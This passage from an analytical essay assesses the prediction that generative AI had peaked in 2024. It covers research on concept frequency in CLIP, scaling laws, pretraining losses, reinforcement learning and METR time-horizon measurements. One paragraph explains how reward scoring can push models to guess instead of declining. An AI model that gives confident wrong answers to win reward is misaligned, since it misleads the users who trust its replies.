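Leaving out the zero column, each step to the right adds between 4 and 14 points.

This is a practical problem because some concepts are far more common on the web than others. More than two thirds of the concepts were extremely rare relative to the size of the datasets, and mostly the same ones were rare in each dataset, even though different people had collected and cleaned the data in different ways. A bigger crawl of the web therefore mostly adds more examples of concepts that are already common. If a concept has 100 examples among 400 million pairs and the mix stays the same, finding 10,000 examples will take 40 billion pairs. Pound's pessimism about simply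 adding data seems well founded here.

### Is it really the frequency?

Another possible reason models do well on common concepts is that a dataset with many pictures of a thing also has more pictures that are nearly identical to the test images. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million pairs most similar to the test images from a dataset of 200 million, then repeated the analysis on a model trained on the remaining 150 million. Accuracy fell substantially, but the log-linear trend remained.

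The second control tested whether the trend came from the similar mix of concepts that web datasets share. The team examined models trained on SynthCI-30M, a set of 30 million artificial images and captions with a deliberately different mix, and found the same trend.

These are good controls, but neither directly tests the effect of adding pictures of one concept while keeping everything else the same. Rare concepts are often inherently harder. Many of the rarest in this study are bird species or aircraft models that look very much like others of their kind. The synthetic data partly addresses this problem because it breaks the web's usual link between rarity and difficulty, but difficulty could still explain some of the slope. Accuracy also dipped for some very common words, probably because words such as "watch", "bear" and "bridge" have several meanings.

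The evidence on image generation is weaker, which matters because the episode's title is about generative AI. The main results for the 24 text-to-image models use an aesthetic score, an automatic rating of how attractive a picture is, so an attractive picture of the wrong bird would score well. The team also measured how well pictures matched their prompts, but the automatic version of that measure relies on CLIP, which itself has trouble with rare concepts. Human ratings from an earlier benchmark didn't follow the trend consistently.

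Udandarao and colleagues therefore ran a small study in which six volunteers compared Stable Diffusion's portraits of 360 public figures with real photographs. The more often a name appeared in the training captions, the better the likeness, again following a roughly log-linear trend. This test is more relevant, but it covers only one model and one type of picture.

### "Let It Wag!"

The team turned the rarest concepts into a new test, "Let It Wag!", a pun on the long tail of the distribution. It has 130,000 test images covering 290 concepts, such as eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. The team collected only images from after January 2023 to limit overlap with the models' training data, then checked the labels by hand.

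All 40 CLIP models in this part of the study did worse on it than on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories. Here are six of them, with accuracy in per cent:

| Pretraining dataset | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet | Let It Wag! |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M | 150 | 17.1 | 3.0 |
| CommonPool | 150 | 57.8 | 21.0 |
| OpenAI's original data | 428 | 75.5 | 45.3 |
| LAION-2B | 151 | 66.6 | 41.8 |
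| LAION-2B | 2,540 | 80.1 | 63.5 |
| DataComp-DFN | 986 | 83.4 | 71.9 |

The text of the paper puts the drop at up to 20 per cent, but the gaps in its full results table range from 11.5 points for the DataComp-DFN model to 36.8 points for the CommonPool model. Some of the gap is presumably due to species and aircraft that look alike rather than to rarity, since CLIP was already known to be poor at fine distinctions.

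Image generators had trouble too. When asked for an ocarina (a small wind instrument) or a chuck-will's-widow (a bird), Stable Diffusion models produced something else. In a more systematic check of just 25 rare and 25 common concepts, the team used each generated picture to search a collection of real photographs. The search found the right concept less often for rare concepts than for common ones, by 8 to 17 points.

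The two LAION-2B models in the table trained on the same dataset, so the larger one had no extra examples of rare concepts such as wormsnakes. Yet it was 22 points more accurate than the smaller one on rare concepts, compared with 13.5 points on ImageNet. Udandarao and colleagues noticed this pattern among high-capacity models generally and wrote that these seem to be closing the gap. They left open how model size affects the slope of the trend. The official description of the episode therefore nearly reverses the paper's findings, which are most encouraging for larger models.

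### From a trend to a peak

If the log-linear trend is exactly right, accuracy keeps rising as data is added, but more and more slowly, until it reaches 100 per cent. Whether this looks like a plateau depends on how fast the data grows. Progress becomes very slow if developers add the same number of examples every year, but stays steady if they multiply the data by ten every few years, which also multiplies the cost by ten. The trend therefore implies a peak only if developers run out of money or data. That is plausible for things that are rare on the web, but it needs its own evidence.

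A bigger gap in the argument is that the trend compares different concepts within one dataset, while the hope Pound was questioning is about growing the whole dataset. The first table suggests that the trend is a poor guide to the effect of that growth. In CC-3M, concepts with 10 to 100 examples get 17 per cent. A dataset 130 times as large should have a few thousand examples of each, and CC-3M concepts that common get 39 per cent, so the trend would predict 39 per cent for the larger dataset. In LAION-400M, which is about that much larger, the actual figure is 71 per cent.

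The forecast fails because it leaves out what a model learns about one concept from pictures of others. Performance on concepts with 10 to 100 examples in each dataset rose from 17 per cent with CC-3M to 57 per cent with LAION-400M. A network that has seen many birds presumably needs fewer pictures of a tropical kingbird. Some of the improvement must have other causes, since the two datasets differ in more than size (proper nouns had been removed from CC-3M's captions, for instance). Even so, the slope within one dataset does not measure how much a bigger dataset would improve performance.

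The zero column also poses a problem, because the model trained on LAION-400M was right 52 per cent of the time on concepts that supposedly never occurred in its data, far better than guessing. Either it generalised to things it hadn't seen, contrary to the paper's title, or the count missed many examples. Udandarao and colleagues favour the second explanation and left these concepts out of their main plots because the counts are noisy. They are probably right, given how strict the counting was. But then the counts for other rare concepts in that dataset must also be too low, which makes the left-hand end of its trend line unreliable.

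Another question is how much of this applies to language models such as GPT, which most people understood "generative AI" to mean in 2024. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's post *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, which shares the paper's title, recommended the episode and took the results to mean that training GPT models with more data and computing power would bring diminishing returns. The commenter concluded that artificial general intelligence was unlikely "without significant algorithmic breakthroughs".

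The study included no GPT-style models, but earlier work gives some support for extending its argument to them. Kandpal and colleagues had found that language models answer factual questions better when more of their pretraining documents deal with the fact, and other researchers had found that models do arithmetic better with common numbers than with uncommon ones. The parallel is close for rare facts, because nobody can work out an obscure person's birthplace from general principles. It is looser for reasoning, where a method learned on common cases may also work on rare ones.

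Udandarao and colleagues also counted concepts one at a time, and they say they didn't analyse new combinations. A frog on stilts, the channel's favourite test of an image generator, combines two fairly ordinary things that hardly ever occur together, but they counted frogs and stilts separately. Yet handling new combinations is a large part of what people mean by generalisation, and image generators could already do some of it in 2022.

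Finally, the trend was found with the training methods of the time. The team saw the same trend with SLIP and CyCLIP, two improved versions of CLIP's training, so it doesn't depend on a single method. But all these methods learn from whatever image-text pairs are found on the web. The paper lists some possible solutions, including letting a model look up descriptions of unfamiliar concepts, ordering the training data better, and making synthetic examples of rare concepts.

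Viewers argued about this at the time. In a thread that barsoap started on Lemmy, a discussion site, a user called bamboo thought it naive to infer a peak from a limit on one aspect of language models. bamboo said developers could still make small models as good as large ones, let models handle longer texts, or have two models debate a question to get a better answer. barsoap replied that the paper was about the need for data, not the number of parameters. That correction is fair, but it addresses only part of the comment, since none of bamboo's examples depends on collecting exponentially more data.

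Another viewer, Murvel, took the paper to argue that returns would diminish long before models reached general intelligence "no matter our computational techniques". Womble correctly replied that the argument covered only current techniques. Murvel then fell back on the point that models had so far improved through added data, which is a reasonable basis for a short-term guess but not for claiming a limit.

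In the best exchange, the user chrash0 brought up the familiar claim that a baby can learn to recognise elephants from a single example, and said that OpenAI must know about the problem and be working on it. If the claim is even roughly true, the need for so much data comes from the method rather than the task. barsoap agreed that AI could get there, but said of the systems of 2024 that it was "just not possible with the current approaches", because babies develop their own strategies for learning, whereas developers were only refining networks that can't. The two disagreed about whether steady refinement would be enough. The paper can't settle that, because every model in it learned in much the same way.

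## What AI progress since May 2024 says about the prediction

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, four days after the episode, and Google made several AI announcements the same week. In its notice of Pound's France 24 interview, the University of Nottingham contrasted his doubts with that news.

The episode contains three claims that people remember as one prediction, and they have fared very differently. The first is that a model performs better on concepts that appear more often in its training data. The second is that adding pretraining data, with everything else unchanged, brings smaller and smaller gains. The third and boldest is that generative AI as a whole was near its peak, though this comes more from the episode's title than from Pound.

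### Rare things are still harder

Later tests of CLIP support the frequency claim and extend it to combinations of objects, which the original study had left out. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025), Wiedemer and colleagues, some of whom had worked on that study, tested CLIP on images whose objects never occurred together in the pretraining data. The frequencies of the individual objects predicted its performance well. To recognise a frog on stilts, then, CLIP needs many images of frogs and many of stilts, but not necessarily any of frogs on stilts. This makes the need for data more manageable, because 10,000 objects make about 50 million pairs, and no dataset will cover them all.

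Unusual pairings of objects still make models less accurate. Qu and Xie (2025) compared how often two words share a caption with how often they would by chance. CLIP's accuracy was 14 points lower on the most unlikely pairings than on the most usual ones, even when both objects were common. They found a similar but weaker effect in models that use CLIP to answer questions about pictures.

Neither study enlarged the dataset, which is what Pound asked about. Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind did so in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025). Scores on many standard tests hardly improved at that scale, while scores on tests of culturally diverse images improved more, which the researchers attributed to better coverage of rare concepts. Whether ten times the data is worthwhile therefore depends a lot on how much one cares about rare concepts.

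Language models show something similar with obscure facts. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual questions, GPT-4o got 38 per cent right. GPT-4.5, a much larger model that OpenAI released in February 2025, got 62.5 per cent. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, got only 47 per cent. This fits the earlier point that nobody can work out an obscure person's birthplace by reasoning.

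So the frequency claim was right about CLIP and is probably right about rare facts in general. Outsiders can't draw the original plot for the flagship models of 2026, because the labs don't publish their pretraining data.

### More data, smaller gains

For text, researchers had measured the diminishing returns well before the episode. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and fitted a formula to the loss, which is the average error in predicting the next token:

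$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. Extra data reduces only the last term, which is 0.179 at 1 trillion tokens, 0.094 at 10 trillion and 0.049 at 100 trillion. The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.085 and the next by only 0.045. Later researchers have disputed the constants but not the general shape.

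By late 2024, people in the industry were reporting the effect. The Information wrote in November that OpenAI's next big model, code-named Orion and later released as GPT-4.5, was a smaller improvement over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company that year, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. In December he told a conference that data was not growing because "we have but one internet".

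Actual measurements came two years later, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining losses of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), even though this helped competitors. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of $e^{-0.99}$, or 37 per cent, and a loss of 0.91 means 40 per cent.

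Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, had much the same loss as GPT-4, released nearly three years earlier. He concludes that OpenAI's progress between the two models came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning.

The flat stretch is not conclusive, partly because OpenAI measured the losses on a small sample of its own code rather than on general text. GPT-4o also has a larger vocabulary than GPT-4, so it splits the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each harder to predict. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for this. If it didn't, the chart understates the improvement.

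*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. In that fit, losses fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. OpenAI has since reached a loss below 0.8. A model with a loss of about 0.76, which corresponds to a typical probability of 47 per cent, "started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics", according to overfeed.news.

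*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) treats the chart as proof of its title. The chart does show that pre-training hasn't plateaued, but it doesn't refute the claim about data. It plots loss against the date, and Raschka would like to see loss plotted against the computation used in training. Without that, or the amount of data, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the fall in loss came from more data and how much from better methods.

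Anthropic has given a partial answer for its own Claude models. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Kaplan added that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations each. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, so each of these models used less than about five times as much. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for research, partly because finding better algorithms takes many experiments.

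Pound was therefore right that more data alone brings shrinking gains, and he had said that better methods might get around this. They did.

He returned to the supply of data in late 2025, with an episode on research suggesting that more new web content came from AI than from people. Episode Calendar gives its subject as "why this might be a problem". The usual worry is model collapse, which Shumailov and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024. Suppose one text in 1,000 mentions a certain bird, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly generates 1,000 texts. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of them mentions the bird. A second model trained only on those texts would then learn nothing about it, and neither would later models trained the same way. Rare concepts disappear first, which would make the frequency problem worse.

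But developers can keep the old data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that models avoid the collapse when generated text is added to the original data instead of replacing it. OpenAI's fastest recorded progress in pretraining came in the months after the episode, so generated text has evidently not stopped progress yet.

### Learning from attempts

While progress from pretraining was flat, the labs turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. OpenAI previewed o1, its first model of this kind, in September 2024. The Chinese lab DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with R1, whose weights anyone could download. Pound covered DeepSeek on the channel within weeks. According to the official description in Episode Calendar, the model "requires far less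 hardware and investment".

DeepSeek also explained its method. For example, the model might attempt a maths problem eight times and get it right twice. With 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25, so the right answers are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the right answers and lowers it for those in the wrong ones, roughly in proportion to these differences. Nobody has to write solutions for the model to copy. In DeepSeek's purest test of this, accuracy on a hard American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent without any new pretraining.

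This is the best single piece of evidence against reading the 2024 paper as a limit on AI, because the network had already seen all the web text it was going to see. Kaplan's post has more of the same kind. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on it, lists models' pretraining losses beside their scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
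|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o1 had the same loss as GPT-4o and scored 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than either and still came out below o1, though it had done much better than o1 on obscure facts. Pretraining did help, since GPT-4.5 was 10 points above GPT-4o, but in this period it was the more expensive way to gain less.

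On 24 February 2025 another guest, Jakob Foerster of the University of Oxford, presented "No Regrets - What Happens to AI Beyond Generative?", which Episode Calendar describes as being about "what happens after Generative AI plateaus". The title echoes *No Regrets*, a 2024 paper by Rutherford, Foerster and colleagues on how to choose practice tasks for a reinforcement learning system. They prefer tasks with a high value of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the system's current success rate. This value is highest when the system succeeds half the time, and zero when it always or never succeeds.

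The DeepSeek example shows why the rule makes sense. If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Much of the next progress did come from Foerster's field. The description's claim of a plateau is harder to defend, since reinforcement learning improved generative models themselves.

### The record since the episode

Whether AI as a whole has peaked is a question about the best systems, however their makers improved them. Single benchmarks are poor for this, because good models soon get nearly everything right. The research group Epoch AI therefore merges many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, the method is item response theory, which exam designers use to compare pupils who sat different papers. In its simplest form, the expected score of a model on a benchmark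 is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha (C-D)}}$$

where $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha$ how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty gets 50 per cent. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, a model 10 points better gets 73 per cent and one 40 points better gets 98 per cent, after which the benchmark can hardly tell models apart and harder ones have to take over. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known results together.

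When the episode came out, the best released model was GPT-4 Turbo, with a score of 127. Gemini 3 Pro reached 154 in November 2025. Epoch AI found that over about two years the best score grew almost twice as fast as in the two years before.

The index ranks models much more reliably than it measures the gaps between them, so 20 points now may not mean as much as 20 points did in 2024. But the ranking is enough to look for a peak, which requires only that later models stop being better than earlier ones. Epoch AI also dated the speed-up in its index to April 2024, a month before Computerphile asked whether generative AI had peaked.

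METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a more intuitive unit. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to models. For each model, they fitted a curve of success against the time people needed. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. It measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the model works. A model with a horizon of 27 hours would succeed about half the time on tasks that take people 27 hours. On a typical curve, it would succeed 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of up to about seven hours.

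METR's Sydney Von Arx came on the channel in spring 2025, when the longest horizon was about an hour. According to the description in Episode Calendar, the rate at which AI can stay "on task" was doubling every seven months, which might be AI's Moore's Law (the old rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years). At that pace, a one-hour horizon in March 2025 would have grown to about seven hours by November 2026.

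The forecast was too cautious. By January 2026, when AXRP published the interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 had reached a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The forecast in Von Arx's episode was still far better than the one in the episode about a peak, because it extended a measured trend in what models could do, whereas the other inferred a limit from one factor.

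One reason for the speed may be that AI now helps to build AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

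The claim that generative AI was near its peak in May 2024 was wrong, and by a wide margin.

### Where the scores flatter the models

A more modest sceptic could say that the models have mainly improved at tasks a program can mark. Reinforcement learning needs a score, which is easy to produce for maths and code. METR's newest tests included work that is harder to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

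Some valuable work, such as choosing a new research direction, is hard to score because success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm. According to Newsroom America, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks and thought a fuller understanding would need much more work.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. Extrapolating METR's chart using models' index scores gives task lengths at 80 per cent success that are 33 times what OpenAI saw in its own work and 41 times what Google saw. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the chart to predict when AI will replace researchers. It gives much less support to the idea of a peak, since OpenAI's internal figure also grew between June and October, but more slowly.

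Guessing is another source of errors. The testing firm Artificial Analysis counts how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined to answer. Training can encourage guessing. Under the scoring in the DeepSeek example, a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while declining to answer earns nothing. Developers can discourage guessing by taking points off for wrong answers, but this doesn't supply the missing facts, and the 2024 paper's point about rare concepts still applies to those.

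### Pound's later view

Pound seems to have kept to his position. In 2026 he appeared on the podcast of David Bombal, who makes videos about computer networking and security. According to the show's own description, in Audible's *Will LLMs Will Be Replaced By Better Models?*, the episode explains "why the scaling laws are plateauing", and one chapter is titled "Is AI scaling over?". According to a summary on daily.dev, apparently of the same interview, he argues that scaling has plateaued and that AI is a bubble but still transformative. Neither text quotes him, and "scaling" could mean data, model size, computing power or all three.

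If he meant pretraining, OpenAI's training losses support his prediction up to the end of 2025, but they then fell faster than at any time since GPT-3.5. If he meant AI as a whole, the evidence was already against him when he made the prediction. According to the summary on daily.dev, he also predicted that the hype will fade as costs exceed revenue. That could happen even while the models keep improving, because a better model can still cost more to build and run than its customers will pay.
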